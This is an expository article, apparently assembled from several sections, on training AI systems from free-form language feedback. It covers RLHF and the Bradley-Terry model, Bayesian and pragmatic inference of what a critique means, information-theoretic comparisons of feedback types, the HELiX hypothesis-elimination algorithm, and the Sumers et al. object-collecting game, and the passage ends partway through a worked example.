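# Language feedback as a training signal for AI systems, and the problem of inferring what it means

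## What language feedback is and why learning from it is an inverse problem

Language feedback is free-form text, such as a critique, correction or explanation, about something an AI system has produced or done. Developers use it to train the system. In the more common methods of teaching a system what people want, a person only chooses the better of two outputs (comparison feedback) or gives an output a number (a scalar reward). Text can convey much more than a choice or a number, but the learner has to infer what the person wants from what they wrote, and researchers have no simple model of how people comment that would let them calculate this.

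Suppose someone asks a language model to summarise a newspaper article about a drug trial. The article's main point is that the investigators stopped the trial early because the drug was damaging patients' hearts. The model's summary omits this, but correctly states that the trial enrolled 4,000 patients at 32 hospitals, that the patients took one tablet a day, and that a public research council paid for the trial.

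A reader who sees this could mark a second summary as better, give this one 3 out of 10, or write, "You left out why they stopped the trial. Nobody cares how many hospitals took part." Her choice between the summaries wouldn't show which difference decided it, since the winner may mention the heart damage but may also be shorter or better written. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this known weakness of comparisons to the small amount of information in each label, which makes it easy for a learner to credit the wrong feature. The score of 3 would show that she thought the summary was poor, but only the written comment identifies the omission.

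### From a choice to a reward

The standard way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers sample outputs from the model being trained, called the policy, and collect people's judgements of them. Next, they fit a reward model, which learns to predict how favourably people would judge an output. Finally, they train the policy by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy.

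A reward model gives out numbers, while the data are mostly choices. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects them. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The predicted probability that a person chooses output A over output B depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Many researchers also multiply the rewards by a coefficient β, which is large for a careful judge and close to zero for someone who picks at random.

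The formula is precise, fits on one line, and lets a computer infer a rater's preferences from their answers. Researchers don't regard it as an accurate description of human judgement, and Kaufmann and colleagues list several alternatives, including one in which the rater follows the formula nine times in ten and otherwise answers at random.

Running it backwards is the point. The formula goes from preferences to behaviour: given what a person values, it yields the probability of each choice. A learner sees the behaviour and needs the preferences. Inverse learning is the general term for inferring the goals or preferences that would explain what a person said or did, and Bayes' rule states the task exactly. Write w for the person's preferences, y for the output and u for the person's response to it. Then

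p(w | u, y) ∝ p(u | w, y) · p(w)

Here p(w) is the learner's belief about the preferences before the response, and p(w | u, y) is its belief afterwards. The likelihood, p(u | w, y), is the probability that a person with preferences w would respond to output y with u.

When the feedback is a comparison, y is the pair of outputs and the Bradley-Terry model gives the likelihood. Suppose the reader wants either the news or brevity, and the learner starts out thinking both equally likely. Summary A reports the heart damage at some length, while summary B is short and omits it. A's reward is 2 higher than B's if she wants the news and 1 lower if she wants brevity. She picks A. A reader who wants the news would pick A 88% of the time, and a reader who wants brevity would pick it 27% of the time. The learner's belief that she wants the news therefore rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about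 77%.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to almost any human act by treating it as an approximately rational choice. Their method needs the set of options the person chose from and a grounding function that maps each option to behaviour the learner can evaluate. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the act is evidence that she prefers a robot standing still to whatever the robot was about to do. In a comparison, the options and the grounding function are already given, because the person chooses between two outputs and each output is itself the behaviour to evaluate.

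### What a comment leaves to the learner

When the feedback is a written comment instead of a choice, p(u | w, y) is the probability that a reader with preferences w, having read this summary, would write those two sentences about hospitals and stopping the trial. Nobody has a formula for that probability, and it would have to cover a lot, as this comment illustrates.

Grounding is the problem of linking the words of a comment to the outputs, actions or features they are about. "Why they stopped the trial" refers to something that appears nowhere in the summary, so the learner has to find it in the article. "How many hospitals" refers to part of one sentence. The problem arises even in simple speech, and *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Can you hold that door?" The words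 alone don't show whether the speaker means the door she has just passed or the one she is walking towards, although any bystander would know.

It is also unclear how strongly she means it. "Nobody cares" is literally false, since a statistician might care how many hospitals took part. She may want the figure removed, or she may only think it should not come first. A more reserved person with the same preferences might have written "perhaps a little less on the logistics". A learner that infers strength from wording alone will draw different conclusions about two people who want the same thing.

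The comment also has a scope, the range of situations the speaker means it to apply to, which she has not stated. It could cover only this summary, all summaries of drug trials, or summaries of news in general. If the learner removes the figures from every summary, including one of a company's annual accounts, it is overgeneralising, which means applying a comment outside its scope. The opposite error is to fix this summary and learn nothing for the next one, which wastes most of what the comment could have taught the learner.

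Finally, she left things unsaid. She didn't complain about the sentence on funding, perhaps because she approves of it, or perhaps because she stopped typing after the worst faults. Jeon and colleagues give an example of what an omission can tell a listener. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving. But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would presumably have told it to, so the robot should conclude that the person wants it to go somewhere by a dry route. This is pragmatic inference, which means inferring what a speaker means from why they chose those words over others they could have used.

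### Why nobody can write down the speaker

Linguists have a formal theory of pragmatic inference called the Rational Speech Act framework. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates it with three objects (a blue square, a blue circle and a green square) and four possible words ("blue", "green", "square" and "circle"). A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a 50% chance of being the one meant. A pragmatic listener also considers how the speaker chooses her words. In the simplest version, she picks each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would then find the right object. She uses "blue" for the blue circle only a third of the time, because "circle" is unambiguous. Both words for the blue square are ambiguous, so she uses "blue" for it half the time. With no other information, a pragmatic listener who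 hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a 60% chance.

The calculation depends entirely on the list of four words. Jeon and colleagues prove no exception: their choice model, applied to language, is equivalent to the Rational Speech Act model, and it gives the probability of an utterance as

P(u | w) = exp(β · R(u)) / Σ exp(β · R(u′))

where R(u) is the average reward, under preferences w, of all the behaviours consistent with u, and the sum runs over every utterance u′ the speaker might have used. To compute R(u) the learner must already have solved the grounding problem. And the formula describes instructions, which a speaker can give before anything has happened. It has no place for y, the flawed output that provoked the comment, so a critique needs a further account of which faults people choose to mention.

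The sum over possible utterances is no easier to compute. According to *Colors in Context* (2017), the set of possible utterances in open language grows exponentially with utterance length and may not be finite. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words. A program can sample a few candidates instead of using the whole set, but people differ in what they might have said instead, and a listener is uncertain which alternatives a given speaker had. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) left open how to represent those varying expectations in a Rational Speech Act model.

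This problem remains open in 2026. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) write in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* that theories of which alternatives matter have not led to computational models that can handle open-ended language, and that researchers mostly specify the alternatives by hand for a restricted set of examples. The paper's three case studies used language models instead. The models were reliable at proposing alternatives but weaker at evaluating them, and they did better on intuitive judgements than on theoretical or formal measures. This is a problem for Bayesian learning from comments, because calculating a likelihood requires sound numerical values for the alternatives as well as a good list of them.

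One qualification is that Tan and colleagues did build a likelihood for natural speech. Their system assists a person in a simulated world and assumes that she plans for both of them, selects a few salient steps of the plan, and puts those steps into words. A language model, given examples of commands paired with sentences, estimates how probable her sentence is for each candidate command. The system adds up these probabilities to get the likelihood of the sentence under each plan, combines that with the likelihood of her movements, and uses Bayes' rule to infer her goal. When she asks for "the red key" and there are several, the system can infer which one she needs. It inferred goals more accurately than GPT-4V, a leading multimodal model of the time, and its inferences closely matched those of human raters.

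The puzzle world made inference easier, though, because the person could want only one of four gems, so the program checked every goal. A reader of summaries could want indefinitely many things, and nobody could list them all for a program to check. The utterances in the puzzle world were also limited to requests about the next few moves. The paper acknowledges that its speaker model misses some of the reasons people prefer one wording to another.

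Guessing at a speaker model also carries a risk. Kaufmann and colleagues report a result by Milli and Dragan that compares people who act only to get a task done with people who choose their behaviour to teach. A learner that mistakes someone doing the task for a teacher always does worse than a learner that makes the opposite mistake. The result concerns reward learning in general, but it is a reason not to read too much into a casual remark. If the reader of the summary wrote her comment quickly, without weighing the alternatives, an elaborate theory of why she did not mention the funding will mislead the learner.

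### How the feedback types compared in 2023

Casper and colleagues compare language feedback with the other kinds of feedback in use in a short passage of their July 2023 survey. The passage is still a good description of the trade-off between how rich feedback is and how efficiently people can give it. They class this trade-off as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

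Comparisons were the most common type of feedback. They don't show precisely how much better the winner is, which can distort what a policy learns. In the survey's example, an evaluator always values type A actions at 1. She values type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value in the other 60% and counts them as 0. A wins most of the comparisons, although B has the higher expected reward. Scalar scores would capture the gap, and Casper and colleagues call them significantly more expressive. But people calibrate scores poorly, find them harder to give than comparisons, disagree with one another more, and change their scores depending on the order of the examples.

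With labels, the person sorts an output into a category, which takes little effort but fails when no category fits. If the reader of the summary can tick only "inaccurate", "too long" or "badly written", she will tick whichever comes closest, and the learner will be trained as if that were exactly what she meant. With correction feedback, she would rewrite the summary herself, and the reward model could learn to rank her version above the original. Rewriting takes a lot of effort, and the result depends on her skill.

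They say language lets people convey a large amount of information per evaluation, which reduces ambiguity and the risk of giving the system the wrong goal. But they call capturing language feedback in a reward model "a challenging inverse learning problem", and say imprecise speech and cross-cultural differences in language use complicate it significantly. They cite work from 2019 to 2023 on inferring or shaping rewards from language, which they thought might lessen the difficulty, but say nobody had yet applied those techniques to large language models.

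This was an expert judgement in a survey, and the passage does not measure how much imprecision or cultural difference hinders a learner. Its last claim is also narrower than it looks, because by 2023 researchers had already trained language models on written feedback without inferring a reward.

### Two routes from a comment to a changed policy

A developer can first use the comments to estimate a reward that represents what people value, then train the policy against that estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general advantages of a separate reward model: developers can fit it with ordinary supervised learning, test it in isolation, and use it to improve the policy on outputs that no person has judged. In the drug trial example, the reader's two sentences would help determine a function that scores every later summary. This approach needs a likelihood for comments, or a workable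 substitute, and a mistake at this step can do real harm. Casper and colleagues stress that a policy under strong pressure to score well on an imperfect reward tends to get worse at what people actually wanted.

The alternative is to change the policy directly. A language model reads the summary and the comment and writes a refinement, a new version that takes account of the critique, and the policy then learns to imitate such refinements. Casper and colleagues put these methods outside their definition of RLHF because they have no reward model. The methods also have no explicit w or p(u | w, y), but they only partly avoid the inverse problem. The refinement still depends on what the model takes "nobody cares" to refer to and how much weight it gives the remark, and the later training determines how broadly the policy applies the lesson. Unlike reward modeling, this process produces no explicit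 estimate of the reader's preferences for a developer to inspect.

Researchers were actively pursuing both routes by September 2026, when *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field. The survey orders training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep, from those that keep the whole critique available during training to those that reduce a judgement to a single number. Keeping the whole critique preserves the most information but can teach a model to follow criticism even when it is wrong. Reducing feedback to a number discards the explanation but makes it far easier to collect at scale. The survey finds no formal guarantees about when verbal feedback speeds up learning or produces a better policy, so there is not yet a theory of when the richer signal is worth its drawbacks.

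## How much more a comment can tell a learner than a score

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a signal conveys. A learner gains one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question if it had thought both answers equally likely. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit. A score on a k-point scale carries at most log₂ k bits, or 2.3 bits for five points and 3.3 for ten.

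The limit for text is far higher. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives log V as the most a model can learn from one token, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 16.6 bits per token, so a comment of twenty tokens could in principle carry about 330 bits.

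Real feedback falls well short of these ceilings. Suppose a rater's choices match her real preferences only 75% of the time. Before she chooses, the learner is 1 bit uncertain about which of two outputs she prefers. Afterwards it is still as uncertain as it would be about a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The binary entropy formula measures that remaining uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

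H(0.25) is 0.81, so the comparison carries 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. The learner would need more than five such comparisons to gain as much information as from one error-free answer.

For text, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the comment and the person's preferences. Write W for the preferences and U for her response to a given output. Then

I(W; U) = H(W) − H(W | U)

which is the learner's uncertainty about her preferences before it reads the response, minus its average uncertainty afterwards. Length doesn't appear in the formula. A comment can run to three paragraphs and have almost no mutual information with what its author wants, for example if she spends them describing her own experience of drug trials.

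In the earlier example, the reader of the drug trial summary was equally likely to want the news or brevity. Her choice between the two summaries gives the learner 0.30 bits of information on average about which she wants. The comment "You left out why they stopped the trial" would leave the learner almost certain, so it gives nearly 1 bit. It can't give more, because the learner started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

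A comment's advantage therefore grows with the number of things its author might have wanted. If the learner thinks 64 different complaints are equally likely, a comment that clearly names one of them gives it 6 bits. The learner would need at least 32 comparisons, at 0.19 bits each, to get as much information, even if someone chose every pair of outputs perfectly.

### Why compressing a critique adds nothing

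A developer may have a language model read each critique and convert it to a number, because standard training methods accept numbers. The conversion can't add information about what the critic wants. Call the number S. If the converter works only from the comment and the output, then S depends on her preferences only through U, and the information in the comment and the number together can be split in two ways:

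I(W; U, S) = I(W; U) + I(W; S | U) = I(W; S) + I(W; U | S)

The term I(W; S | U) is zero, because a score computed from the comment adds no information for a learner that already has the comment. The term I(W; U | S) can't be negative. So I(W; S) ≤ I(W; U), which is the data-processing inequality. The two sides are equal only if the comment adds no information about W once the score is known. This is rarely true of a critique. For example, "You left out why they stopped the trial" and "This is clumsily written" might both be converted to a score of 3 out of 10.

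Despite the inequality, converting a comment into a score can still be useful. A large language model has learned a lot about what people usually mean by their complaints, so a learner that can't read will get more from the model's score than from the text. But that knowledge came from the model's training data, not from the critic. The inequality doesn't cover a score that the critic gives herself, because she knows more about her opinion than she wrote in the comment. She might write one sharp sentence about a summary she otherwise liked, and an 8 out of 10 beside it would show that she liked it overall.

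### How few bits training by reward supplies

The same calculation applies to training models by trial and error. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that this training yields about 1 bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict every token of an example, yields an amount that grows with the example's length. In one of the company's runs, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. The company trained only a small add-on to the model, with about 3 million adjustable numbers, and found that this worked as well as adjusting the whole model, as would be expected if there was very little to store. By the same estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte, from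 5.3 million attempts.

A verdict of right or wrong usually carries less than 1 bit per attempt. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, and if it never solves the problem, the verdict carries none. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written feedback between this sparse signal and a complete demonstration of the right answer. A critique can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a repair, and it costs less to collect than a demonstration.

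*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a self-described speculative essay, argues against ranking training signals by their raw number of bits. Right-or-wrong rewards often improve a language model dramatically within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Training the same model to imitate its own successful attempts supplies far more bits but works less well. The essay's explanation is that the single bit in a right-or-wrong reward concerns exactly what the developer wants, whereas most of the bits in a text concern incidental wording, which acts as noise. According to the essay, so few bits are enough only because earlier training has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour.

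This fits the case for measuring feedback by mutual information rather than length, and it is a fair warning about long critiques. But the argument assumes the reward is right, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a known answer. A reader's score of 3 out of 10, however, is a vague and unreliable sign of what she wants, so the score's one advantage over a comment, that all of it is relevant, is much weaker.

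### Learning when the rewards are hidden

Bits measure how much a comment could tell an ideal learner, but not how many rounds of feedback a learner needs before it acts well. Xu, Nie and colleagues study the number of rounds in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, first posted in June 2025 and published in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper is a partial exception to the lack of formal guarantees that Tayal and colleagues reported.

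In their set-up, a learner repeatedly chooses an action a from a finite set. Every action has a reward r*(a) between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it and receives only a piece of text, o. They measure its performance by regret, which is the reward it loses over T rounds by not always taking the best action:

Regret(T) = Σ (r*max − E[r*(aₜ)]), summed over the T rounds

A good algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

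No algorithm could learn to act well from feedback that had nothing to do with the rewards. Xu and colleagues connect feedback to rewards through hypotheses. A hypothesis, written η, is a text that describes the situation fully enough to determine the reward of every action and the feedback that action would receive. For a system that recommends films, it might begin "the user enjoys fantasy movies produced in the 21st century". One hypothesis, η*, is true, and the learner has to act well without being told which one it is.

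So η plays the same role as the preferences w in the Bayesian version of the problem. Instead of a likelihood for comments, Xu and colleagues require something weaker, a hypothesis verifier. This is a function ℓ(a, o, η) that returns 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with receiving feedback o on action a, and a penalty of up to 1 if it is not. The verifier checks only whether the feedback contradicts the hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis is true or the action was good.

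Their example is a coin that lands heads with probability η, which is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads or tails, and the feedback is "match" or "miss". Suppose it guesses heads and receives "match". The verifier returns 1 for the hypothesis η = 0, because a coin that never lands heads couldn't have produced this feedback. It returns 0 for η = 0.1 and η = 0.5, because either of those coins could have.

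This also shows what the learner loses by using a verifier instead of a probability. A match on heads is five times as likely with the fair coin as with the 0.1 coin, so Bayes' rule would shift the learner's belief towards the fair coin. A verifier that rejects only impossible hypotheses will never separate the two, however many times the coin is tossed. Richer feedback could make this possible. If the learner guessed heads and was told that the guess was too optimistic because the coin seems to favour tails, a suitable verifier would reject the fair coin at once.

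### Counting the surprises

How quickly a learner can succeed depends on how much the feedback on past actions reveals about the rewards of future ones. Xu and colleagues measure this with the transfer eluder dimension. An action is informative if two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but disagree about that action's reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each one is informative when the learner tries it. If the dimension is small, a few pieces of feedback are enough to determine the rewards of all other actions. The dimension is infinite if the feedback is random text.

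In symbols, an action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓᵐⁱⁿ(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

The expectation is over the feedback O that would arise if η′ were true, and ℓᵐⁱⁿ(aᵢ) is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis in H, the set of all hypotheses, achieves on that feedback. The first condition means η fits the feedback from η′ almost as well as any hypothesis could. The second means the two hypotheses nearly agree on the reward of a. An action is ε-transfer independent if it isn't dependent. The dimension, dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε), is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it.

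The definition adapts the eluder dimension that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, in which the learner predicts rewards from rewards it has already observed. Here the learner predicts rewards from text, which is why the name includes "transfer".

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to a learner that must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, each chosen from n options. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. In an example with 10 options and 5 steps, there are 100,000 possible chains. The table gives the order of the dimension for four kinds of feedback, ignoring constants, and the number of bits in the first reply if all chains are equally likely at the start.

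| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | With n = 10 and L = 5 | Bits in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | n^L | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first wrong step | nL | 50 | 0.5 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 3.7 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

A task with five steps and ten options at each step has 100,000 possible chains. If the learner is told only that a chain failed, it rules out one of them. If it is also told where the first error is, it can try options for that step until the error moves to the next one, which takes about ten tries per step. A correction gives the learner the right option for the step, so the number of options no longer matters. The learner doesn't have to search at all if it is given a full demonstration.

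The largest drop in the table comes from giving the learner the position of its first error, although this reply seems to add the least. It is a single number from 1 to 5, and on a random first attempt it carries only half a bit, since the first step will usually be wrong. But it lets the learner solve five small problems in turn instead of one enormous one. A comment can save a great deal of effort without being long or offering a solution, provided that it identifies the part at fault.

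Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result about feedback they call discriminative, where any two hypotheses that predict different rewards for an action also differ in how well they fit the feedback on it. For such feedback, the transfer eluder dimension is never larger than the ordinary eluder dimension, apart from a constant that rescales the verifier's penalties. Learning from the text is then no harder than learning from the rewards, which makes sense if the reward can be recovered from the text.

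Ordinary comments may not be discriminative. "You left out why they stopped the trial" identifies a fault but doesn't show whether the summary deserves a 3 or a 6, so hypotheses that disagree about the score could fit the comment equally well. Comparisons aren't discriminative either, because they show which output is better but not the reward of each one. The theorem doesn't apply in such cases, although the feedback may still be very useful.

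### The HELiX algorithm

To show that a learner can exploit a small dimension, Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm called HELiX, for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. It starts with every hypothesis and a random action. After each piece of feedback, it computes the average penalty of every remaining hypothesis and discards those that do worse than the best one by more than a set margin. If some action would be optimal under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward predicted by any of them. Under this principle of optimism, either the prediction is right and the learner collects the reward, or the feedback helps show that the hypothesis is false.

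The search for a shared best action avoids unnecessary exploration when the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. In the coin game, tails is the best guess if the chance of heads is 0 or 0.1, and as good as any guess if the coin is fair. HELiX could therefore choose tails without identifying the coin. The same step lets it stop exploring when feedback states the best action, whereas an algorithm designed to learn every reward would continue needlessly.

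The regret of HELiX over T rounds is at most of order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √dim_TE

leaving out some logarithmic factors. N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Because T is raised to a power below 1, the average loss per round falls towards zero, though slowly: halving the bound on it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's penalty has a more convenient form, such as a squared error, the exponent improves to 1/2 and halving takes four times as many. The dimension enters through its square root, so reducing it from 100,000 to 50 lowers the bound by a factor of about 45.

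The bound is only an upper limit on regret, so a large dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If the feedback always names the best action but the other actions' rewards could be anything, the dimension is infinite, yet HELiX solves the problem in one step. Xu and colleagues leave open what measure would capture the true difficulty.

For their experiments, they built a version of HELiX using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each turn, the model wrote several hypotheses about the game (three in the runs for which they report costs) and proposed an action for each. It then scored every action under every hypothesis. If one action scored highest under every hypothesis, the program played it. Otherwise, it played the action with the highest single score. The baseline was the same model producing one line of reasoning and one action.

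In Battleship, the program had 20 turns to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it found out whether it had hit a ship and, if so, what kind. Xu and colleagues used 20 layouts and scored the program with rewards it couldn't see, such as 0.5 for a hit that didn't sink the ship. In Minesweeper, the program had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares, guided by numbers showing how many mines lie next to each uncovered square. HELiX collected more reward than the baseline in both games, and Xu and colleagues describe a large margin in Minesweeper, where gathering information matters most. HELiX also beat a version of itself that didn't search for a shared best action.

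These results are encouraging but limited. HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than its way of exploring. The theory assumes that an action has the same reward every time, which isn't true in either game. In Battleship, for example, a second shot at the same square can't hit anything new. The feedback was also just a map and a few stock phrases, so the learner didn't have to work out what "hit" referred to or how strongly the speaker meant it.

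### What the guarantee assumes

The regret bound depends on four assumptions, and each is harder to satisfy when a person comments on a summary than in a board game.

The learner must be able to work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis. In the summary example, it would have to score every possible summary against a description such as "wants the main finding first and few details about how the trial was organised". Xu and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge. In the Battleship runs, the model was instructed to rate how well each action matched the hypothesis. Under the hypothesis that an undiscovered ship lay around square A5, it gave A5 a score of 1.0 and a square elsewhere 0.1. If such scores are wrong by up to δ, the bound gains a term proportional to δT. More feedback doesn't remove this loss, because it recurs in every round.

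The verifier is a much bigger assumption. A verifier can determine which hypotheses the reader's remark about hospitals contradicts only if the remark's grounding, strength and scope are already settled. The theory assumes they are, and describes how fast a learner could proceed from there.

A verifier needs less than a full model of the speaker, because it never has to compare her words with everything else she might have written. But a cautious verifier that rejects only flat contradictions will eliminate few hypotheses, as with the two coins, while one that reads more into her words will eliminate more and sometimes eliminate the true one. The figures of 50 and 5 in the table are for verifiers that understand the feedback perfectly. The language-model version of HELiX has no separate verifier. The program prompts the model for hypotheses that fit the history and relies on it to leave out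 the rest.

Feedback must also be unbiased, which means that the true hypothesis has the lowest penalty on average. Occasional slips by the speaker or the verifier cancel out over many rounds, but consistent errors accumulate. If the reader complains about length whenever a subject bores her, each complaint makes the learner more confident in the wrong hypothesis, that she wants shorter summaries. Xu and colleagues show that if the verifier's average error can reach Δ, the bound gains a term that grows in proportion to T, at a rate of order √Δ. Ignoring constants, an average error of 0.01 could add 0.1 to the bound in every round.

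Finally, the true hypothesis has to be among those the learner considers. In theory, the learner can include an enormous number of hypotheses to be safe, because the bound depends on their number, N, only through a small power of its logarithm. A program that writes down three at a time can't do this. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found that the candidates included the true hypothesis in about 96% of the steps. They present this as support for the assumption of unbiased feedback, but it is at least as much evidence about whether the model generates the right hypothesis at all. They could check this because the hidden board in Battleship gives a definite answer. There is no such answer to check against for the reader of summaries, who may not have decided what she wants.

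The theory also covers only learning in context. The program keeps the record of actions and feedback in the text it gives the model, and nothing changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If the program deletes the record, the model loses what it learned. The 50 and the 5 count rounds of feedback on a single problem, so they don't predict how many comments a developer would need to train a model. To improve summaries for readers who have never commented, a developer has to train the lesson into the weights. That training may lose part of what the comment conveyed, or apply the lesson to summaries the comment wasn't about.

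## Inferring rewards from a teacher's chat messages: the object-collecting game of 2021

The inverse problem can be manageable if the task is so small that a program can list everything a comment might refer to. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) used a simple computer game of this kind and let people write whatever they liked about how someone else played it. The paper appeared in 2021 at AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference. The paper's programs estimate the rewards that would explain a person's comments, then act on the estimate.

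### The game

Two people play together. The learner steers a robot around the screen and collects coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points, but can't see their values. The teacher can see the values, watches the learner play, and then sends chat messages.

Each level has 20 objects, five in each corner, and the learner has eight seconds, which is only enough time to reach one corner. There are 31 ways to take at least one of the five objects in a corner, so a level has 4 × 31 = 124 possible outcomes. Sumers and colleagues call each outcome a trajectory and treat the game as a single choice among them. This removes planning from the problem, so the learner only has to infer what the teacher values.

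An object's colour shows whether collecting it gains or loses points, and its shape shows how many. In one version of the game, pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. The researchers shuffled the colours and shapes to make 36 versions and gave each teacher one of them. Because they had assigned each teacher's "preferences", they had a correct answer to check each learner against.

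Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and formed 104 pairs. Participants earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $1.00 that depended on the learner's score, so teachers had a reason to teach well. After a practice level, each pair played 10 levels, or episodes. They count 1,040 messages, one per episode, although a teacher could send several lines in a row. They kept the messages of teachers who misunderstood the task or lost patience with learners who ignored them.

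### Three forms of feedback

The messages took three forms, which differ in what they refer to.

Evaluative feedback, such as "Not a good move", refers to what the learner has just done. A program can't learn from it without a record of the objects the learner collected.

In imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", the teacher says what the learner should have done. To use it, a program has to identify which objects were in the top left corner, where the learner may never have gone.

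Descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", refers to the features of the objects. Its meaning doesn't depend on what the learner did or how the level was laid out, so it applies most directly to the next level.

Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive in 34% and imperative in 6%. The total is over 100% because some episodes contained more than one form. An automatic classifier labeled the feedback and made some mistakes, so the percentages are approximate. Sumers and colleagues think imperatives were rare because it is harder to specify the best set of objects than to say which features are desirable.

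Teachers mostly described the objects at first, then switched to evaluating the learner as its scores improved. On level 6, where learners did badly, the trend reversed. Switching from description to evaluation is sensible, since a learner that already avoids yellow objects doesn't need to hear about them again. But the most explicit messages then come early, and a learner that fails to understand them will later receive mostly praise and blame. Research on human students suggests that these would help it less. According to *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task*, feedback with a lot of information about the task has the strongest effects on learning, while simple reinforcement and verdicts of right or wrong have the weakest.

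### From a message to a reward

Sumers and colleagues assume that the reward for a trajectory is the sum of the values of the objects in it. If w lists the weight of each feature and n lists how many times each feature occurs, the reward is w · n, the sum of each count times its weight. The learner must infer w.

The program splits each message at punctuation and treats each piece as a separate comment. It then runs VADER, an existing tool that rates how positive or negative a text is, and multiplies the result by 30 to get a sentiment score, ζ, between −30 and 30. "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16.

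Next, the program decides which form the comment takes, using a simple statistical classifier that the researchers trained on 685 comments from pilot experiments. The form determines the target features, f, which are the features the sentiment is about:

- For evaluative feedback, f counts the features of the objects that the learner collected.
- For imperative feedback, f counts the features of the objects in the corner that the teacher named.
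- For descriptive feedback, f marks the features that the teacher mentioned.

"Top left would have been better" is a criticism, but it scores +17, the same as "Keep it up excellent". The positive score is correct because it applies to the objects in the top left corner. If the classifier mistook the comment for evaluative feedback, the learner would conclude that the teacher liked the objects it had just collected.

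Finally, the program updates its beliefs about the weights by Bayesian linear regression, which assumes that

ζ ~ N(f · w, σ²)

The sentiment follows a normal distribution whose average is the total value of the target features and whose variance is σ². When σ² is large, sentiment is an unreliable guide to value.

This formula replaces the likelihood that nobody can write down. It predicts how positive a comment will be given its target, but not which words the teacher will use or which target she will pick, so the program doesn't need a list of the other things she might have written.

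### A worked example

Suppose there are only two features, and the learner's initial belief about their weights is N(0, I). This means that its best guess for each weight is 0, with a variance of 1, and that the two guesses are independent. Let σ² also be 1. After one comment, the learner's best guess becomes

w = f × ζ / (σ² + f₁² + f₂²)

If the teacher praises feature 1 with a sentiment of +10, then f is (1, 0) and the weights become (5, 0). The first weight moves only halfway to 10 because the learner counts the comment and its initial guess equally, and the second stays at 0 because the comment gives no information about feature 2.

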